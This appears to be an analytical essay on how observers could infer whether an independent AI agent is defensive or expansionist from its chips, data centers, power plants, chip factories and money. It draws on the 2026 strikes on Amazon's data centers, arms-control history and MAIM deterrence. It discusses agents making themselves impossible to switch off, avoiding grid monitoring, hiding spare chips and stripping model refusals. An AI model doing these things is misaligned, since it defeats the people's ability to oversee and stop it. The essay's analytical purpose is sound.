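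Much depends on whether finding flaws or fixing them is slower. Suppose a software owner has 1,000 flaws to fix, and AI lets both the owner and an attacker find them all in a day. An owner who can repair only 100 a day leaves the attacker 900 to try on the second day, while one who can repair all 1,000 at once leaves none. A whole society, with its old hospital computers and understaffed town councils, probably resembles the first owner. A single AI agent that controlled all its own machines might be closer to the second, and would then find defense easier than Corsi and colleagues suggest.

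A neighbor could not tell from the owner's chips whether it meant to defend or attack. The owner's repairs can even add to her worries. If they run the same software, the owner could use any flaw it has found and fixed on its own machines to attack hers until she fixes it too. The owner could signal that it means to defend by reporting each flaw to her promptly, giving up some of its ability to attack her, but the signal would be weak if it could withhold the most useful flaws.

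Good defenses can also alarm others even when they can't be used to attack. Rohlf points out that hacking gives small states a cheap way to reach much stronger ones. If AI made the stronger states' networks very hard to enter, the small states would lose that access and might see this as a threat. Missile defenses around cities cause a similar fear.

Corsi and colleagues hold that advanced AI systems are "generally agnostic to offensive or defensive orientations". They allow for "some notable exceptions" but do not list them, though their definitions suggest where exceptions might lie. They count AI-enhanced malware and autonomous weapons as offensive applications, and fraud and intrusion detection as defensive ones. These are finished tools built around a model. A program that detects intruders on its owner's network is better evidence of defense than the model inside it. Corsi and colleagues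 add that a single AI system may favor attack in one field and defense in another.

However, they ask whether an AI system makes society as a whole safer or less safe, and deliberately set aside contests between two parties, so their subject differs somewhat from the problem of two suspicious agents. An agent that made itself impossible to switch off would be well defended but might make everyone else less safe. Under their definitions, that protection could count as offensive.

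Even if the technology doesn't determine whether a system attacks or defends, people can still influence this through access and safeguards. Corsi and colleagues think that tight control over who can use a system may limit both attack and defense, however capable the system is. OpenAI first gave access to GPT-4 to approved developers, then gradually let in more people. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or monitor its use for signs of an attack. A developer would have much less reason to vet users if it could build a model that can repair flaws but can't exploit them. Vetting therefore suggests that the developer can't separate the two abilities well enough inside the model, and the chips that run the model are even more general.

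Safeguards are also much easier to change than chips, since an owner who can modify a model may be able to remove its refusals without replacing any hardware. Corsi and colleagues report that the free availability of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, helped people create WormGPT, a model for cybercrime. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size would take up less than a tenth of the memory of one H200, so no threshold based on the size of a stockpile would detect it.

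Controls on access also require someone other than the user to enforce them. A company that rents out a model can refuse customers or monitor what they do. An AI agent that owned its chips and held its own copy of the model would be both provider and user, so its neighbors would have to trust it to enforce the rules on itself.

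## Data centers: what siting, customers and use show

An owner of chips has to put them in a building, power them and decide who may use them. A suspicious neighbor can look at where the building stands, how well the owner protects and conceals it, who its customers are and what else is on the site. She could learn more from these choices than from the chips, provided that security seekers and expansionists tend to choose differently and that an expansionist would have to give up something important to copy a security seeker.

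### What a facility adds to its chips

A data center, unlike a fort's guns, can reach any computer on the internet, and distance only adds a delay. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip to a site 3,000 kilometers away takes about 30 milliseconds. That delay would barely matter to an agent that spent hours looking for flaws in a neighbor's software.

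Delay matters more for weapons that are already moving. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that armed forces often want computers close to where they will use them, because delay is the main obstacle to using AI in very time-sensitive operations. A data center near a border might therefore be there to guide drones across it, or to guide interceptors against a neighbor's drones, which is at least as urgent.

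Some data centers can move. Amazon makes self-contained ones for the US Department of Defense, which can send them to places with little infrastructure. Jervis's reasoning about guns implies that a data center that can travel with an army should worry neighbors more than a fixed one. But an agent that fears attack would also want computers it could move out of danger, and one that plans to expand could keep all its computers in fixed data centers until shortly before it attacked.

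Large data centers are hard to hide. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, compares them to small cities. Their owners can hide what happens inside, and most do. The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, do not publish client lists or disclose where they run each client's work, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. Since nearly every ordinary company keeps its customers secret, an observer learns almost nothing when a suspicious owner does the same. A concealed building would be more unusual, but an agent trying to protect itself would also have a reason to conceal one.

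Knowing who owns a data center is informative mainly when the owner already has a known role. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes a five-gigawatt campus planned by G42, an AI company that the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates controls. A neighbor could take his involvement as a sign of military plans, or of how much the Emirates wants an income that doesn't depend on oil. Ownership wouldn't help the neighbor judge an independent AI agent, because the owner would be the agent being judged.

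A security seeker and an expansionist both need money, so either could rent out most of the chips in a large data center, and the paying customers would give the site an innocent reason to exist. Suppose an agent with a one-gigawatt site rents out 800 megawatts. It still has 200 for itself, and if it can evict its customers in a day, its neighbors get a day's warning before it has all 1,000. An expansionist has another reason to take on respectable customers, because others will hesitate to bomb a building that a hospital depends on. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), Luke Moffett and Alannah Travers ask whether armed forces that share computers with hospitals and schools are using civilians as a "digital shield".

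Drones, laboratories and weapons factories on the same site are better evidence than the data center itself, because their designs limit what they can do. An owner has little use for short-range interceptors if nobody attacks it, but it could use drones that fly 1,000 kilometers to attack a neighbor that had no forces. Suppose that 40 percent of expansionists and 5 percent of security seekers would build a factory for such drones (these numbers are invented). An observer who finds one should raise her estimate that the owner is an expansionist from 20 percent to 67 percent. If she looks carefully and finds none, her estimate falls only to 14 percent, because most expansionists would not have built one. An agent that attacked through networks, for example, wouldn't need drones. Laboratories are harder to interpret, because studying a disease to treat it takes much the same equipment as studying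 it to spread it.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Israel and neighboring countries. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Damage also put a third AWS center, in Bahrain, out of action. AWS said a drone had landed near it, while RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether Iran narrowly missed the building or was aiming at something else.

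Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). People in the Emirates could not use some banking and food-delivery apps. AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that one disaster should not stop everything, but a second zone in Bahrain went down in April. In September the company said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or one of its three Emirati zones, as Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported.

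Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centers "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, the Guards also said they had targeted the Bahrain center because Amazon supported the US military. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Iran didn't know what the centers were doing, while the second implies that it either knew something about these buildings or thought Amazon's work elsewhere was reason enough to attack.

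Nobody has published evidence that any armed force was using the three centers. Amazon is one of four companies that share a US military cloud contract worth $9 billion, and it hosts Maven, an American system that helps commanders analyze intelligence. But the US government generally requires contractors to keep its military data inside the United States or on American bases, and moving it to a commercial center in the Gulf would need special permission. According to Just Security, any military use was therefore more likely to involve running AI systems than storing data. Other countries' armed forces could also have been customers.

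Analysts drew different conclusions from this lack of evidence. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought the centers were very likely purely civilian and that attacking them was therefore unlawful (Anna Desmarais, *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, 2026). Moffett and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security gives no final verdict, but considers the strikes unlawful if the centers had no military use and were not about to have one.

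RUSI's analysts think Iran very likely hit the Emirati data centers on purpose and very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used them. Iran could have had other reasons to attack, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf or disrupting daily life. It might also have hoped to see American or Israeli operations falter, from which it could have learned something about the centers' customers. If RUSI is right, the attack is poor evidence of what the centers were for, because Iran had reasons to attack them whoever their customers were.

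US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. Moffett and Travers say there is too little information to judge whether those strikes were lawful.

### Nature, location, purpose and use

The law of armed conflict has a two-part test for whether a building or other object is a military objective. The test comes from a 1977 treaty, but it also binds countries that never joined the treaty. First, the object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Second, destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian, and nobody may attack it directly.

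| Criterion | Question | Answer for a shared commercial data center | Can an outsider judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | What kind of thing is it? | An ordinary business | Usually |
| Location | Does its position help military action? | Only in unusual places, such as inside a base | Mostly |
| Purpose | Will an armed force use it? | It depends on plans and contracts | Rarely |
| Use | Is an armed force using it now? | It depends on whose work the servers are running | Hardly ever |

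A tank or a barracks is military by nature, and some data centers are nearly so, such as the one South Korea built to hold its defense documents and operational plans. RUSI treats any data center that an armed force owns or operates as a lawful target. A commercial data center has no comparable military feature. AWS, for example, protects its buildings with the fences, guards and cameras that any company might use.

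Lawyers usually apply the location criterion to places such as a bridge or a mountain pass. Moffett and Travers think a data center could meet it by standing inside a secure military area, where being close to the fighting makes it more useful. The location of the campus in the Emirates could mislead an observer. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that showed a map of the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, and threatened it. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. An article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), treated this as proof that the Emirates had tied the project to America's wars. A satellite photograph can show how far the campus is from the runway, but not whether the base uses the computers or whether the planners simply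 wanted cheap desert land that was already defended.

In this test, "purpose" means intended future use, which is a narrower question than whether an owner means to attack or defend. Moffett and Travers give the example of a center with an explicit contract to host military AI later. Just Security warns that a contract between Amazon and an armed force is not enough alone, because the law applies to the particular building. The future use must also be almost certain. An outsider would need to see a contract that named the site, or the plans behind it.

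Use is usually the decisive criterion for a shared center, and it is the hardest to check. Cloud companies move work between buildings to balance the load, and customers can move theirs to another country, so an attacker whose information was accurate a day ago might hit the wrong building. The building may also be in a country that is not at war. Israel's military intelligence, for example, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

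The second step raises another difficulty, because cloud companies keep copies of data in several places. UNIDIR says that an attacker should ignore the copies when judging whether destroying a center offers a definite advantage. Just Security agrees that an advantage can be definite even when copies exist, but says the copies reduce it. The size of the advantage matters later, when the attacker has to weigh it against the expected harm to civilians.

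Lawyers also disagree about how to count that harm when a center serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military and would not count civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count them. Moffett and Travers argue that bombing a shared center may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers.

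The law generally requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that an object is civilian. A very vulnerable neighbor might do best to take precautions at a 5 percent chance of expansionism, as in the earlier example, but the law would forbid it to bomb a data center on so little evidence.

Like most of the arms-control evidence, the legal test distinguishes military from civilian use, but not attack from defense. In a war between two countries, a data center that guides one side's air defenses and a data center that plans the other side's invasion both contribute to military action, so both are lawful targets.

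### Telling a threatening AI project from an ordinary data center

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data center. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

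The scheme needs a way to spare data centers that only run consumer services. The main dividing line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without people. To detect such a recursion, states would use spies at first and later agree on AI-assisted inspections. They could also build data centers in rural areas, where a strike would be less likely to kill civilians.

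This dividing line does not depend on intent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Russia to feel threatened by an American superintelligence even if the United States promised to use it peacefully, because Russia could not rely on the promise. A country might start a recursion only because it feared a rival was about to. Under MAIM, the rival should still treat it like a country that wanted to rule the world.

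In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would watch chips, computing power and data centers, which may be poor indicators of how close a rival is to superintelligence. In his example, American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a project that is really a national cloud computing service. Officials could also underestimate a rival, because satellite photographs don't show better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less hardware than they expected.

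Arnold adds that progress could come in sudden spurts, that many laboratories at many sites would be hard to watch, and that spying itself causes trouble. A spy close enough to judge a rival's progress may also be able to steal the work, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe found in their dead zone.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a country has 20 large data centers and is running a recursion in one of them. A rival's intelligence service has a 90 percent chance of identifying it and a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other 19. On average, the service would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

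Other critics question whether rivals would get a warning in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the scheme assumes a stage of AI progress that rivals can both monitor and stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs red lines that states can monitor and clearly communicate. David Abecassis, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. If it took 14 days and a rival needed 20 to notice, the rival would get no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. If it took six months, the same rival would have more than five months left after noticing.

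They also reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence. Without their scheme, frightened states would still spy on each other and consider sabotage. The scheme would at least encourage them to talk, accept inspections and start with milder measures. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid.

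The first reply is a fair defense of MAIM as an alternative to an unregulated race. It does not make a recursion any easier to see, and Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this by relying so much on inspections that states have yet to accept. The comparison with the power grid is weaker. Everybody would notice if the grid failed, so a vague threshold does little harm there. To detect a recursion, a rival would have to notice that the work in a data center had changed from people using AI for research to AI working alone.

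### Burying the next one

The Emirates started reconsidering their campus soon after the strikes. They had planned to put five gigawatts of computing on a single ten-square-mile site. In September 2026, four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were also considering blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and underground halls. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

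Like missile defenses around a city, these measures would help both an owner that only wanted to survive and one that planned to attack and expected retaliation. Whether they should worry a neighbor depends on how unusual they are. Suppose that, before anyone had bombed a data center, 40 percent of expansionists and 10 percent of security seekers would have buried theirs. An observer who found a buried one should have raised her estimate that its owner was expansionist from 20 percent to 50 percent. After Iran's strikes, perhaps 80 percent of expansionists and 70 percent of security seekers would bury theirs, and the same discovery should raise her estimate from 20 percent to only 22 percent. These figures are also invented, but it is hard to dispute that the strikes made a hardened data center weaker evidence of expansionism.

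A security seeker that fears sabotage has an obvious reason to harden its buildings, and it may refuse inspectors because they could find its weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But they go too far in saying that if a state hardens its project while refusing demands for transparency, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The evidence of belligerence is stronger when an owner has turned down an inspection it could have accepted safely.

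In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) start from the opposite idea, that more resilient AI systems and infrastructure would help to deter conflict. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. A country that expects its data centers to survive an attack has less reason to strike first in a crisis. Their argument is strongest if the owner fears losing its computers more than it wants to use them against someone. For an expansionist, resilience removes one of the risks of attacking.

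Both sides assume that owners can choose how exposed their data centers are. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that the largest data centers give off too much heat to go underground easily, so a state with the most advanced projects would remain vulnerable for some time. The Emirati plans do not disprove this, since officials were considering only some underground sites and had not announced a final design.

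Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive data, including the armed forces', in facilities inside mountains. This would help separate military work from civilian servers, which Moffett and Travers believe states have a duty to do. But if the Emirates bury only the military sites, Iran will be able to identify them by looking for tunnels.

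## Power plants, chip factories and money

A data center inside a mountain still needs electricity, replacement chips and money to pay for both. An agent that wanted to be self-sufficient might therefore buy power plants and a chip factory, and keep a large reserve of money. An observer who cannot see inside the mountain may be able to measure these resources instead.

### Electricity as a ceiling on computing

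A power plant's operator can switch its output from a town to a data center within a day, so the output alone doesn't show the owner's purpose. But chips need power, so an observer who knows a site's supply can work out the most computing it could do.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.75 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt site could therefore support

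*1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ (0.7 kilowatts × 2.5) ≈ 571,000 chips*

The multiplier comes from a newer type of server, so it may not fit the H200 exactly. At xAI's Colossus data center, 200,000 chips needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is 1.5 kilowatts each, or 667,000 chips per gigawatt. For a newer chip rated at 1,000 watts, Epoch's multiplier gives 400,000 chips per gigawatt, though each chip would do more work.

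An observer can use the number of chips at a site to estimate the largest training run it could do. If 571,000 H200s ran at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days, they would do about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The observer could rule out a much larger training run there in that time, but would not know what the operations were for.

She can also compare owners. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts at full power, almost as much as New York State's peak demand. An agent with one gigawatt would have about 3 percent of that 30 gigawatts.

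Outsiders already make estimates like these from satellite images and permits. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from Epoch AI (2026), describes two ways to estimate how much power a site's computers draw. One is to infer it from the cooling equipment, which is visible from above. The other is to multiply the number of chips by the power each one's server draws, which is more reliable but needs data that are harder to get. To estimate the power of the whole site, Epoch multiplies the result by about 1.2 if a giant cloud company runs the site and 1.4 otherwise. An observer who knew only that an independent AI agent's site drew one gigawatt would not know which multiplier applied. Dividing by 1.2 gives 833 megawatts for the computers, and dividing by 1.4 gives 714.

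The ceiling on computing also rises as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the most powerful AI data center of 2026 would have the computing power of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 100,000 for the leader in mid-2024. Much of that growth needed more electricity, but an owner can double its computing without a new power line by switching to chips that do twice as much work per watt.

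Spare electricity is useful to an attacker only if the attacker has chips to run with it. Suppose an agent owns a one-gigawatt plant, uses 200 megawatts and sells the rest to a city. It could cut the city off in minutes, but it would need another 457,000 H200s to use the other 800 megawatts for computing. A neighbor who was sure that the agent had no spare chips would have time to prepare before new ones arrived. If the agent had chips hidden in a warehouse, the neighbor would lose most of that time.

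### A private plant or a grid connection

An agent that buys electricity from a public grid depends on the grid operator, which has a record of how much the agent uses and can disconnect it. An agent with its own plant and no grid connection avoids this monitoring and the risk of disconnection, but it may still need fuel. An efficient gas plant producing one gigawatt burns roughly four million cubic meters of gas a day, so whoever controls the pipeline could stop the plant by cutting off its supply. A nuclear reactor can usually run for 18 months or more between refuelings, so its owner could withstand a fuel cutoff for much longer.

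A private plant is therefore good evidence that the agent does not want anyone to switch it off, but security seekers and expansionists both want that. Ordinary companies also build plants when they cannot get a large enough grid connection in time. A neighbor also cannot infer much from a data center being next to a power station, because the availability of power determines where companies build AI data centers, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

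Choosing to depend on a grid that neighbors control would be more informative, because the neighbors could then stop the agent. Suppose 40 percent of security seekers and 10 percent of expansionists would accept this (again, the numbers are invented). An observer who initially sees a 20 percent chance that the agent is an expansionist should lower that to 6 percent if the agent accepts. If it refuses, she should raise it only to 27 percent, because most security seekers would refuse too.

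The signal is weaker if the agent has batteries, generators or a second data center elsewhere, or if it could attack quickly. Neighbors could interrupt an attack that took a week, but if the agent could break into their computers in ten minutes, they might not notice in time to cut its power.

### What a chip factory can switch between

A chip factory makes circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Its machines add layers of material, print patterns on them with light and etch parts of them away, repeating these steps hundreds of times. The patterns come from a set of stencils called masks. The same machines can make a different chip with a different set of masks, and contract manufacturers routinely make many customers' designs on one line.

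Switching a chip factory to a new product still takes months. Making the masks for an advanced chip can take several weeks, and a wafer then spends roughly three months in the factory. Designing the chip often takes more than a year, but engineers can do that beforehand in an ordinary office.

Other changes take longer. Upgrading a production line to a new process generation, a set of machines and methods that makes smaller or more efficient transistors, can easily take a year or more. The factory has to install the machines and then adjust the process until enough of the chips work. Switching between logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data, is also slow. The most common kind of computer memory stores each bit as a charge in a deep, narrow capacitor, which most logic factories are not set up to make. An accelerator needs both logic and memory, so an agent that owned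 only a logic factory would still have to buy memory.

An observer can estimate a chip factory's output from its size and perhaps from deliveries of its specialized machines. A factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month and gets 40 working accelerators from each would make 800,000 accelerators a month. At 1.75 kilowatts each, they would need 1.4 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data center would be full in about three weeks, so the owner must be planning to sell most of the accelerators, replace old ones or find much more electricity. If the observer saw no customers and several new power plants under construction, she could reasonably predict that the owner's computing power would grow rapidly, but not what the owner wanted to do with it.

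A switch from phone chips to accelerators on the same production line would be harder to notice, because the building and most of the machines would stay the same. She might hear about it from phone companies that stopped receiving chips, or from suppliers of the fast memory that accelerators use. She would get no such clue from a factory that had made only accelerators from the start.

### Detroit's conversion to war production

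American car factories converted more slowly and much more publicly in 1942. People had disagreed beforehand about how hard it would be. In a December 1940 radio speech, *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, the union leader Walter Reuther said the car industry was using only half its capacity and could adapt the other half to make planes. Carmakers objected that Detroit lacked important tools and skills, according to *Debate; Reuther Plan*. The reference publisher EBSCO says many Americans expected a quick conversion, but experienced executives knew retooling would stop production for months.

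The US government froze car sales on 1 January 1942, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942) reported that the government had planned to end production on 15 January but moved the date to 2 February after more than 400 car dealers met a congressional committee. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, has a photograph of workers celebrating the last Ford V-8 on 10 February. American factories made no more civilian cars until October 1945.

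Many car plants converted to war production with almost no new machine tools, but the work was more complicated than making cars. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) compared a Cadillac car engine with an Allison aircraft engine. The connecting rod, which joins a piston to the crankshaft, took 25 operations to make for the car and 93 for the aircraft. The Cadillac's cylinder block was a single piece, while the Allison's had 17 pieces.

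Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, took about two years to reach full speed. It finished its first piece of a B-24 bomber two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and its first complete aircraft flew on 15 May 1942, Business Insider reports. In April 1944 workers built 453 bombers in 468 working hours, or nearly one an hour, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. They had built 6,000 by that September and built another 2,685 before production ended in May 1945. American munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, when it nearly equaled that of all the country's allies and enemies combined, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*.

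Willow Run was a new factory, so its record does not show how quickly a car plant could switch. Ford also built a new aircraft-engine plant, which took eleven months and was making one engine a day when Time's *Big Three's Two Thirds* described it. Chrysler made tanks in a government-owned plant. The government also paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding aircraft factories and converting car plants to aircraft work, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Much of what people remember as conversion was therefore companies moving their workers and methods into new buildings, which would have been even easier for an observer to notice.

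Converting back to making cars was slow too. Time's *AUTOS* reported that, as the industry prepared for the end of the war in Europe, the president of General Motors estimated that by 1 January it would have only 17 percent of the machine tools it needed to make half as many cars as before the war.

Another government watching Detroit in early 1942 would have had months of warning that the United States was about to make far more weapons. It could also have learned something from the products, since a B-24, unlike a car, could bomb distant cities. But the United States had just been attacked and wanted long-range bombers to win a war it had not started.

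A B-24 also remained a bomber after it left the factory, whereas an accelerator has no fixed use. A neighbor who watches an agent convert a chip factory may learn months in advance that the agent will have more accelerators, but not what it will do with them.

### Money set aside for defense

An agent can switch money to a new use faster than it can convert any factory, and setting some aside for one purpose may not change how much is left for others. Suppose an agent has 100 units and already plans to spend 60 on defense, leaving 40 for other things, possibly including an attack. To reassure its neighbors, it puts 50 in an account that can pay only for defense. It pays for the other 10 units of defense from the rest of its money and still has 40 left. If it instead puts 70 in the account, it commits 10 more to defense than it had planned and has only 30 left for other things.

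Restricting money to one purpose changes an agent's spending only if the restricted amount exceeds what the agent would have spent on that purpose anyway. A neighbor who checked every payment from the restricted account would still need to know the agent's original plan to tell whether the restriction had changed anything.

The same substitution can occur with a gift. Suppose a neighbor hopes to make the agent feel safer and gives it 20 units that it may spend only on defense. The agent now has 120 and wants to keep the same proportions, spending 72 on defense and 48 on other things. It can spend the whole gift on defense and add only 52 of its own, instead of 60. This frees 8 of its own units for other things, even though the agent can prove that it spent the gift as promised.

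### What foreign aid shows about substitution

Governments that give foreign aid have a similar worry, that money for schools may indirectly pay for weapons. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (1998), tested how often recipients substitute in this way. In their model,

*extra spending on a sector per dollar of aid to it = 1 − φ + φβ*

Here φ is the share of the aid that the recipient can treat as its own money, and β is the share of an extra dollar of its own that it would spend on that sector. In the gift example, β is 0.6. Defense spending rises by 12 units if φ is 1, by 16 if φ is 0.5, and by the full 20 if φ is 0.

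To estimate φ, Feyzioglu and colleagues used 128 annual observations from 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. They studied low-interest loans because they could not get comparable figures for grants to each sector. Their main estimates for three sectors were:

| Sector receiving the loan | Change in government spending on it per dollar lent | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | +$0.92 | 0.09 |
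| Energy | +$0.36 | 0.65 |
| Agriculture | −$0.05 | 1.08 |

Governments spent nearly all of the transport loans on transport, but loans for agriculture seem to have freed an equal amount of their own money for other things. The estimates for education and health were too imprecise to support a conclusion. When the economists estimated all the sectors together, one version gave a φ of 1.90 for agriculture, although a share can't exceed 1. The transport result was more robust.

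Feyzioglu and colleagues suggest that transport was different because the government had little room to cut its own spending there. Lenders often required it to pay part of the bill, and transport projects are large and hard to divide. An agent's promise to spend money on defense might be more convincing under similar conditions, for example if the agent had to match its neighbors' contributions to a large defensive project that it would not otherwise have built.

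They found no evidence that governments diverted the loans to their armed forces, but their data could easily have missed it. Governments spent about 11 cents of each extra dollar of their own money on defense. If they treated agricultural loans the same way, each dollar lent should have raised defense spending by about 11 cents. The estimated increase was 21 cents, with a margin of error of more than 60 cents either way, which is consistent with both no diversion and the predicted 11 cents.

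The result also depended on which countries were studied. A dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents among the 14 countries, but by only 33 cents in a larger sample of 38. Feyzioglu and colleagues infer that governments in the larger sample used the rest to keep taxes lower.

Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1998), in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?*, also concluded that aid may be partly fungible. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, separated aid that passes through the recipient's budget from aid that does not. Suppose a donor pays foreign teachers 10 units directly while the government goes on spending 50 on schools. An economist who expects to find 60 in the government's accounts will wrongly conclude that it cut its own spending by 10. After separating the two kinds of aid, however, Van de Sijpe found that aid displaced little of the recipients' own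 spending on education or health. A reply, *The fungibility of health aid* (2013), accepted the distinction as valid but called his conclusions overstated.

Aid therefore seems to be only partly fungible, and economists disagree about the extent. They had government accounts to study, but an AI agent might publish no accounts and could hold money through several companies. Its neighbors would then struggle to find out how much money it had, let alone what it would have bought without the promise.

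### Wealth that could become force

Even money that an agent has no plan to spend may alarm others, because it could pay for an attack later. In *Wealth and Power*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls resources like this latent power, the raw potential a state can draw on to build armed forces. It comes mainly from the state's wealth and population. During the Cold War, he writes, American leaders worried about Soviet economic growth and were alarmed by the launch of Sputnik, because they thought the Soviet Union's potential might eventually exceed their own country's.

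Mearsheimer measures latent power between 1816 and 1960 by giving equal weight to a country's iron and steel production and its energy consumption. Total output would have been misleading because Britain's and Russia's were similar for much of the nineteenth century, but Russian peasants ate much of what they produced, so their government could not turn it into guns. An observer of AI agents might count chips and electricity for the same reason. But Mearsheimer stopped using his measure because steel became less important to advanced economies, and chip counts could also become less useful if software improved quickly.

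Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that such power frightens others whatever its owner wants, because they can count a state's material resources but can never be certain of its intentions, particularly its future ones. He therefore expects China's neighbors to focus on its growing economy and armed forces, however peaceful it tries to appear.

He also believes that a state is safest when it dominates its region. If so, security seekers and expansionists would seek much the same power, and the likelihood ratio for almost any stockpile would be close to 1. The owner's motive would also matter less to its neighbors, because even a state that wanted only to survive would try to dominate them.

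Mearsheimer's own history offers a partial exception. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain had close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, yet the others never formed an alliance to contain it. Mearsheimer explains that Britain spent a smaller share of its wealth on its armed forces than they did, and that the English Channel made it hard for Britain to invade the continent. An agent's chips are less reassuring because they may be both its wealth and its means of attack, and because no barrier like the Channel separates computers on the same network.

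A small army does not prove peaceful intentions either. The United States kept one for much of the nineteenth century while it expanded to the Pacific, because its neighbors were too weak for it to need a larger one.

Wealth is also a poor guide to how much force an owner can produce. Mearsheimer estimates that by 1942 Germany, counting the territory it had conquered, had more than three times the economic power of the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union made 24,446 tanks that year and Germany made 9,200. Relative to its wealth, the Soviet Union made about eight times as many tanks as Germany. An observer comparing two agents' reserves could likewise misjudge their strength if one was much better at turning money into working defenses or attacks.

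### Which resource gives the most warning

The table ranks the resources by how quickly they can change use, slowest first, and includes chips for comparison. The last column ranks them by how easily an outsider could measure them, with 1 the easiest. Both rankings are judgments, because nobody has measured either property for AI agents.

| Resource | Time to change its use | What an outsider can measure | Ease of measurement |
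|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Months for a new design, often a year or more for a new process | Its size, machines and approximate output | 2 |
| Power plant | Minutes to redirect the electricity | Its maximum output and often its fuel supply | 1 |
| Chips | Seconds to minutes | Their approximate number, from power and cooling | 3 |
| Money | Seconds to transfer | Little, unless a bank or government reveals it | 4 |

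Power plants and factories also take years to build, so a neighbor who fears that an agent will grow too strong can get useful warning by watching construction sites. If she fears the chips it already has, she learns little from watching construction, because the agent could attack without building anything.

Money is last even though buying what the owner wants with it may take a long time. An agent that ordered a chip factory would wait years for it, and its neighbors would probably see it being built. But if a cloud company had spare accelerators, the agent could rent them the same day. Its neighbors would see no new building or power line, and the company might be the only one to know that the agent had more computing power.

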